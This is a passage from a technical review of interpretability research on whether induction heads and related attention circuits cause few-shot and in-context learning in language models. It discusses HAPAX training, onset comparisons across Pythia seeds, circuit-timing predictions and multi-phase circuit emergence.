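Şahin and colleagues trained two models with one billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which masked 31.7% of the tokens. To check that the effect did not come simply from having fewer tokens to learn from, they trained a third model for 5,000 steps with the same number of masked tokens chosen at random. They tested copying on repeated strings of random tokens:

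| At step 5,000 | Ordinary | Random masking | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying accuracy | 93.7% | 93.5% | 13.3% |
| Validation loss | 2.67 | 2.70 | 3.76 |

Random masking had almost no effect, so HAPAX reduced copying because of which tokens it masked. Copying partly recovered later, but at the end of training the HAPAX model's accuracy was still 66% lower, in relative terms, than the ordinary model's. It also did much worse on tasks whose answer is in the prompt. It correctly picked the first of five listed words 17.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the ordinary model.

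### Few-shot learning without much copying

The main test used 34 tasks that ask for something other than a word from the question, such as a country's capital or a verb's past tense. Each prompt contained five solved examples. Because the right answer sometimes appears among those examples, the researchers also ran a version that excluded it. Average accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Tasks | Ordinary, standard | HAPAX, standard | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
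|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter and spelling rules (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Facts (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

On the standard test, the HAPAX model did almost as well overall as the other model. It was significantly better on 13 tasks and worse on nine. On the version that excluded the answer, it was better on 26 and worse on two. Both models began to improve on this version at about the same time, so weakening copying did not delay few-shot learning.

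The clearest exception is the three sentence-level tasks, which are classifying news stories, judging sentiment and answering common-sense questions. The HAPAX model's accuracy on them fell by three quarters under the standard test. Şahin and colleagues attribute part of the ordinary model's standard scores to copying answers from the examples. The ordinary model's accuracy fell to 4.7% when the answer was excluded, which supports this explanation. But choosing from the labels in the examples is sensible in a classification task, so the HAPAX model may have lost a useful few-shot skill as well as a shortcut.

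The version with the answer excluded is probably unfair in the other direction. Under HAPAX, a token counts toward the loss only if it has never followed the current token earlier in the same context. At "slept" in the example above, a model that copied would predict "ran" and increase its loss. HAPAX therefore removes the reward for correct copying but keeps the penalty for incorrect copying, which teaches the model to avoid repeating what came before. In a few-shot prompt where every answer follows the same punctuation mark, such a model should avoid answers it has already seen, which helps when the right answer is never among them.

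Some individual results fit this explanation. Excluding the answer should not make a task easier, yet the HAPAX model's accuracy rose from 28.6% to 42.8% on naming athletes' sports and from 17.4% to 36.8% on sentiment. In a larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters, the HAPAX model's accuracy on sentiment rose from 28.8% to 86.7%. The averages with the answer excluded therefore probably overstate how much better the HAPAX model is at few-shot learning.

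Translation and the tasks on word forms and meanings allow a fairer comparison, because excluding the answer hardly changed either model's score on them. The HAPAX model did better on both groups. This is good evidence that weakening copying does not prevent this kind of few-shot learning, although the scores for translation are very low.

The main result comes from training each model once. The significance tests account for variation between test questions, but not for variation between training runs. Şahin and colleagues partly address this in their appendices with two more seeds, which they had to run on different hardware and at a different numerical precision, and they found a similar overall pattern. The 2.8-billion-parameter HAPAX model also outscored its ordinary counterpart, by 25.2% to 23.0% on the standard test and by 30.3% to 18.4% with the answer excluded. Şahin and colleagues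 caution that results might differ on tasks that require larger models or more complex reasoning.

### What the token-loss difference was measuring

In the two additional ordinary runs, the token-loss difference (TLD) rose to a peak of 0.45 nats at step 1,600. In the HAPAX runs, it stayed near zero until about step 1,800 and then became steadily more negative. Few-shot accuracy, however, rose at about the same time in the HAPAX models as in the ordinary ones. Using TLD as a general measure of in-context learning would therefore be misleading, because it would suggest that the HAPAX models never acquired any and that more context made their predictions worse.

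The values are probably negative because the model avoids copying. The 500th token of a text has far more text before it than the 50th, so it is more likely to complete a pair that has already appeared. A model that avoids repetition will do badly on such tokens.

Şahin and colleagues also computed TLD using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. On these texts, the ordinary model's TLD did not jump suddenly, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. The jump in the usual measure therefore comes mainly from tokens that copying can predict.

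This finding strengthens Olsson and colleagues' argument that induction heads produced the sudden gain in TLD, because the gain disappears when researchers either remove the reward for copying or leave out tokens that copying can predict. But it weakens the inference from that gain to in-context learning in general. In the additional runs with ordinary training, few-shot accuracy with the answer excluded stayed below 3% until step 3,000, well after TLD had peaked, so even the original coincidence in timing is doubtful for this capability.

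### Were induction heads a prerequisite?

One version of the prerequisite claim is that a model must abruptly form many strong induction heads before it can learn few-shot tasks. HAPAX is strong evidence against this version. The HAPAX model learned the tasks even though only one of its heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and that head's score rose gradually over 1,800 steps.

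HAPAX is much weaker evidence against the claim that a model needs at least some induction, because it weakened induction heads without eliminating them. The HAPAX model could still copy some random strings, and a weak circuit might be enough to help other mechanisms develop. However, several of the remaining heads did not behave like ordinary induction heads. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six made the token they attended to less likely, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model.

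Şahin and colleagues suggest that some prefix matching survives because previous-token heads are useful for other purposes, such as joining fragments of words, and later heads can then use the same information. To test this, they took the output of an early layer at step 5,000 of the ordinary run, when it contained previous-token information, and inserted it into the same model with its initial random weights. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained model rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were also among the strongest at the end of ordinary training, so a slight tendency towards induction may be present before training begins.

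Function-vector heads still developed under HAPAX, and removing them still harmed few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt had suggested that induction heads might be a step toward forming these heads. The HAPAX result makes it unlikely that the model needs strong induction heads to develop function-vector heads, although weak ones could still have helped. The result also doesn't show how function-vector heads develop in an ordinary model, where they may well form from induction heads when those are available.

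Removing the top two previous-token heads reduced the ordinary model's accuracy almost to zero but did less damage to the HAPAX model, which seems to have learned another way to reach similar scores. This counts against the prerequisite claim, but induction heads may still have contributed to few-shot learning in the ordinary model.

A stricter version of HAPAX also masked pairs of tokens that were similar to an earlier pair, which removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss. It came closer to eliminating copying, with copying accuracy at the end of training 89% below the ordinary model's. This model named 29.1% of capitals correctly, almost the same as the ordinary model's 29.6%, and did better at translation. But its average over the 34 tasks was 10.9%, or 12.8% with the answer excluded, both lower than the ordinary model's. Reduced copying might explain the lower average, but so might computing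 the loss on fewer than half the tokens. The random-masking run removed only 31.7% of the tokens and stopped after 5,000 steps, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

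## Does the coincidence repeat across seeds, sizes and tasks?

Blocking one circuit during training without changing anything else is difficult, so researchers also study differences that arise naturally. Models with the same design but different random seeds usually develop at slightly different speeds. If a circuit is responsible for a capability, models that form the circuit late should also gain the capability late. Testing this requires runs in which the circuit forms at different steps.

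### Comparing onsets between runs

Suppose a researcher trains one design from five seeds and records the step at which a circuit forms and the steps at which two capabilities appear (the numbers are invented):

| Run | Circuit | Capability A | Capability B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,100 | 3,400 | 3,200 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 3,100 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 3,300 | 3,300 | 3,400 |
| 4 | 3,400 | 3,500 | 3,400 |
| 5 | 3,500 | 3,200 | 3,600 |

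Both capabilities appear within 300 steps of the circuit in every run, which would look like a close match on a plot of 100,000 steps. But the correlation between the circuit's onset and capability A's onset is zero, while for capability B it is 0.94. Capability A arrives at about this stage of training whether the circuit is early or late, so the match within each run is a poor reason to connect them. (With only five runs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to pass the usual 5% significance test.)

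If the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, all these changes would fall between steps 3,000 and 4,000, and the researcher could not calculate either correlation. A zero correlation counts against the circuit only if the onsets differ between runs by more than the error in dating them. Sometimes they hardly differ. For example, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that previous-token heads emerged at similar checkpoints in every seed of Pythia-14M.

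A correlation of 0.94 could still have a common cause, because some random starting weights may make both the circuit and the capability appear earlier. A partial check is to measure when another capability appears, one that the circuit can't help with. If its onset correlates just as strongly with the circuit's, the runs probably differ in how fast they learn in general.

Pooling models of different sizes makes this problem worse. If larger models learn everything sooner, the two onsets will be correlated across sizes even when they are unrelated among runs of the same size. Comparing seeds within one size avoids this.

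### Fifty runs of Pythia

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In their main test, the prompt was a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, which the model had to supply. They defined the onset as the midpoint between the first checkpoint at which the model's most likely next token was correct and the checkpoint before it. Most of Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a model that first succeeded at step 24,000 would have an onset of 23,500.

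Models of the same size learned the task at very different points in training. Some smaller models still failed at the end of training, after 143,000 steps. All twenty models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned the task, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

A test across runs needs this kind of variation, but Baherwani and colleagues did not measure when the circuit formed independently of the onset. They compared the checkpoints just before and just after each onset. For each attention head, they ran the earlier checkpoint on the prompt, forced that head to use its attention pattern from the later checkpoint, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They then selected the 16 heads with the largest effects. This procedure favours heads that changed between the two checkpoints, so a change in the selected heads at the onset is not independent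 evidence of a coincidence. The procedure would probably also miss a necessary head that had formed 20,000 steps earlier.

The experiment is better evidence for the formation claim. The researchers gave the earlier checkpoint the selected heads' attention patterns from the later one, and this recovered most of the missing performance, so those patterns probably account for much of the jump on that prompt. But they chose and tested the heads on the same prompt, which may exaggerate the effect.

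The onset also depended on the prompt. A single model could learn to repeat one string well before another, even when it used some of the same heads for both. In seven seeds of the 410-million-parameter model, an average of 23% of the heads selected for either of two strings were selected for both, compared with about 5% for random choices. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that a model may learn how to copy and when to copy separately. If so, copying has no single onset, and a circuit could form at the same step as the onset for one string but not for another.

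The evidence is clearer in an artificial task where the right attention pattern is known. The input is 16 random bits, and each of the 16 output bits records whether the number of 1s among three particular input bits is odd or even. A one-layer transformer learned the output bits in sudden steps. In the one step examined closely, two heads switched from attending almost evenly across the input to attending to the bits that determine one output bit, just as the loss on that output bit dropped. With different seeds, the model learned the output bits in different orders and at different times.

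The researchers then added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct inputs throughout training, and the plateau disappeared. In a harder version with eight relevant inputs per output bit, the ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while the model with the bonus learned the task in under 1,000. This is strong evidence that the delay in this task comes from finding the attention pattern. Induction heads may behave differently, as Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge, because they attend to tokens by content rather than by fixed position.

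Changing the training data also moved some onsets. The researchers trained models with 160 million parameters on strings of matching brackets or on cellular automata (rows of cells that update according to a rule) before training them on ordinary text. Across four seeds, both kinds of data made in-context repetition appear earlier, even after counting the extra training. Neither consistently helped with completing numbered lists. Four seeds are few when onsets vary this much, and the experiment recorded when the capabilities appeared but not when the circuits formed.

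### Larger models and other tasks

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for matching onsets over a wider range of model sizes, testing Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on four simple tasks. One was the Mary-and-John task that Dahiya and Blondin also used. Another was to complete a sentence about a war that began in 1732 by giving a later year.

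For models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, they also searched for a circuit at every checkpoint. They estimated how much each connection between components affected the task, then kept the smallest set of high-scoring connections that gave at least 80% of the full model's performance.

In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and the ability to choose a later year followed immediately. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, emerged at 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on the name task. Tigges and colleagues also confirmed with patching experiments that these types of head belonged to the circuits. They concluded that they could be "reasonably sure" that the heads "are responsible for the emergence of performance".

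The patching makes this a better argument than timing alone, but the two sets of curves were not fully independent. At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues added up the scores for each type of head, counting only the heads in that checkpoint's circuit. They note that circuits found while a model still performs badly are generally not meaningful. A head that already behaved like a name mover could therefore be missing from the total until the model became good at the task, which would make the two onsets look closer than they were.

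Tigges and colleagues found that on the name task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned at about the pace of the 160-million-parameter model. General speed of learning would not obviously produce this pattern, so if name-mover heads also formed late in the two largest models, that would support the connection between the heads and the task more than another match at the usual time. The researchers suggest that a limit on how fast the heads form may explain the limit on learning speed, but they left the two largest models out of the circuit search because of the compute required. The slow learning might also be partly luck, given how much results varied across seeds in the smaller models.

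### Different heads for the same job

Comparing runs also requires deciding what counts as the same circuit. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model from six seeds to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text. All six runs learned the task, but each used different heads. Researchers therefore have to find the heads that retrieve the code word in each run and date when those form, because dating "layer 4, head 4" in every run would be meaningless.

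Those heads can also change within a run. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, a companion study by the same author, followed induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE at up to ten checkpoints each. The first two are ordinary transformers, and OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

A head counted as an induction head if it gave the token it should copy at least 50 times as much attention as an even spread would, or about a fifth of its attention on the study's 256-token prompts. Xu had chosen this threshold using a smaller model, in which removing every head above it reduced induction performance to zero. In the three larger models, removing the heads above it produced 94–100% of the full effect, but lowering the threshold to 30 in Pythia 1B would have expanded the circuit from three heads to six.

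In the study, the formation date is the first checkpoint with at least three such heads, which is at about 6 billion tokens for Pythia and 20–23 billion for the other two models. The OLMoE date is only an upper limit, because that model has no earlier public checkpoint. The Pythia date could be anywhere between about 1 and 6 billion tokens, because those are neighbouring checkpoints.

Of the heads that scored above the threshold either when the circuit formed or at the end, only 29–33% did so at both points. In OLMo, the overlap was low because new heads rose above the threshold. In Pythia and OLMoE, some early heads also fell below it. The scores of OLMoE's two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1.

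Ablation showed that some of these heads had left the circuit. In Pythia, removing the heads that later declined lowered accuracy on an artificial copying test by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit formed, but did no harm at the end of training. By then they attended mostly to the first token, a common pattern known as an attention sink. In OLMoE, one declining head instead began attending to the earlier copy of the current token, and removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. The final models got only about 4–5% of these prompts right before any heads were removed, so the later effects are small in absolute terms.

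The study also found a coincidence that did not repeat. In Pythia, induction heads and the first substantial group of attention sinks both appeared by the same checkpoint, so someone who studied only Pythia might have suspected a connection. In OLMo, sinks did not become common until 264 billion tokens, more than ten times the token count at which induction heads appeared. Sinks therefore don't need to be common for induction heads to form. The study trained no new models and had one seed of each, so it can't separate the effects of data, architecture and chance on when sinks and induction heads appeared.

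### What order adds

A circuit that forms before the capability appears in every run is stronger evidence than one that forms at roughly the same time. The consistent order means the capability can't have started the circuit's growth, and it is also unlikely to be a coincidence. If the two events were unrelated and equally likely to come first, the chance of the circuit coming first in all of ten runs would be 1 in 1,024.

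But one event can come before another without causing it. A network may learn simple patterns before difficult ones even if learning the difficult ones doesn't depend on the simple ones. A common cause can also affect one thing sooner than another, as when falling air pressure lowers a barometer's reading before it brings a storm.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* reports an early signal of this kind, called the participation ratio. It measures how many directions a head's outputs vary along when the model reads different prompts:

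PR = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the outputs' total squared size that lies along direction *i*. If everything lies along one direction, the ratio is 1, and if it is spread evenly over ten, the ratio is 10. For the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, the measurements were:

| Tokens (billions) | Participation ratio | Induction score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
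| 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.29 | 48.1 | 171.8 |

The ratio rose tenfold before the head showed any sign of induction, and the study found the same order in all ten final induction heads it examined. However, it compares the point where the ratio is "elevated" with the point where the induction score passes 50, and an early sign of growth will usually appear before a score reaches a high threshold. The ratio also rises in heads that develop other functions. It may indicate that a head is about to specialize, but it doesn't identify the specialization or show that a wider range of outputs helps induction develop.

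### Predicting the date

Predicting when a circuit will form is a harder test than finding that something else tends to come first. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) claims to predict the timing with a median error of 5%. Dong uses the step at which the strongest previous-token head reaches an attention score of 0.5 to predict when the strongest induction head will reach the same score. In five Pythia models, the induction head took about 1.241 times as long as the previous-token head. If the previous-token head reached 0.5 at step 800, the rule would predict that the induction head would do so at about step 993.

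Dong fixed this ratio before testing six other models, and all six predictions fell within 25% of the measured date. OLMo-1B, a model from another family, had a ratio of 1.244. When Dong used 200 random heads as precursors instead, the error was 42.5%.

The ratio comes from a theory in which a circuit forms when all its missing parts happen to align at once. If a circuit has *K* parts and each additional part makes this less likely by the same factor, the ratio should be

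*C* = e^(β(*K* − 1))

where β is a constant estimated from data. For two parts, a ratio of 1.241 gives β ≈ 0.22. But a stable ratio for one circuit fits any theory in which the second part takes about a quarter longer than the first, so the successful predictions do little to confirm this one. Dong also measured how formation time grew with *K* in small models and found that exponential, power-law and linear curves all fitted about equally well from two parts to four.

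More basic reasons for caution are that this is a single-author preprint and that five of the six test models are Pythia variants trained on a deduplicated version of the same dataset. Random heads may also be a worse guide than using no head at all. A stricter test would be to compare against a prediction that every new model forms induction heads at the average step for the five original models. That prediction might do fairly well, since Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads emerged at similar token counts in most Pythia sizes.

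The dates also depend on interpolation. Suppose an induction score is 0.2 at step 1,000 and 0.8 at step 2,000. Linear interpolation gives a 0.5 crossing at step 1,500, while Dong's logarithmic method gives about 1,414. The difference is 6%, slightly more than the reported median error. Across six combinations of threshold and interpolation, the median error ranged from 4.4% to 13.0%. The prediction may well be useful with errors of that size, but the checkpoints are too far apart to support the precision that the 5% figure suggests.

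Even a perfect prediction would connect only the two halves of the induction circuit, without showing what the circuit contributes to a capability. Dong reports that in-context learning on real text appeared at almost the same time as the induction head, while exact copying took 1.27 times as long and a few-shot labelling task about five times as long. Other mechanisms therefore had plenty of time to develop before the model learned the labelling task.

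Dong's predictions are compatible with the finding by Baherwani and colleagues that timing is random, although Dong presents them as a counterexample. The starting weights may determine when the precursor forms, and the precursor may then predict the rest. To test this, a researcher could record when the previous-token and induction heads form in each of the fifty Pythia runs, without using the task to select the heads, and check whether models of the same size learn to copy later when their heads form later.

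### Several circuits in one run

Researchers can also use a circuit to predict how large a gain should be, which is useful when a model forms several circuits in succession. *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2025) studied a small transformer with two attention layers. Each prompt contained four labelled items, followed by a new item to label. An item's label depended on the task, so the model had to work out the task from the examples and could not simply copy an answer.

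With three tasks and one head per layer, accuracy rose in three jumps, each accompanied by a change in the attention patterns:

| Accuracy | What the model attends to |
|---|---|
| 30–40% | Only the new item, so it guesses which task applies |
| About 75% | The new item and the labels in the prompt, without linking those labels to their items |
| 100% | Each example's item and label together |

The middle circuit is the most informative, because it is not obvious why labels alone should help. Minegishi and colleagues worked this out for a simpler version with two tasks, in which every item has its own label. The new item then has two possible labels. If one of them appears in the prompt, it must belong to another item, so the other label is correct. With *K* possible items, the chance that the wrong label appears among the four examples is 4/(*K* − 1). When it doesn't appear, the model has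 to guess, so its expected accuracy is

4/(*K* − 1) + ½ × [1 − 4/(*K* − 1)]

The accuracy predicted from the middle circuit is 79% for 8 items, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. The researchers trained models restricted to that circuit's attention patterns, and the models' accuracy closely matched these predictions. A common cause would not explain why the jump in accuracy stops at the level calculated from the circuit, though it might explain why the circuit and the jump appear together. The match is therefore good evidence that the middle circuit is responsible for the capability at that stage, but it doesn't show that the model had to pass through that stage. Some changes to the data made models skip one or both of the earlier phases.

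Whether circuits formed at the same time as jumps in accuracy also depended on the number of attention heads. With two heads per layer, different circuits developed in parallel and accuracy rose much more smoothly. The attention measures still changed markedly, and around step 30,000 one head showed a pattern like the middle circuit's. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that similar changes may happen in large language models whose loss falls smoothly, which would fit the hidden breakthroughs that Kangaslahti and colleagues found. Without a jump, however, there is no timing to compare with the circuit's formation, so connecting the circuit to the capability requires ablation or a change to training.
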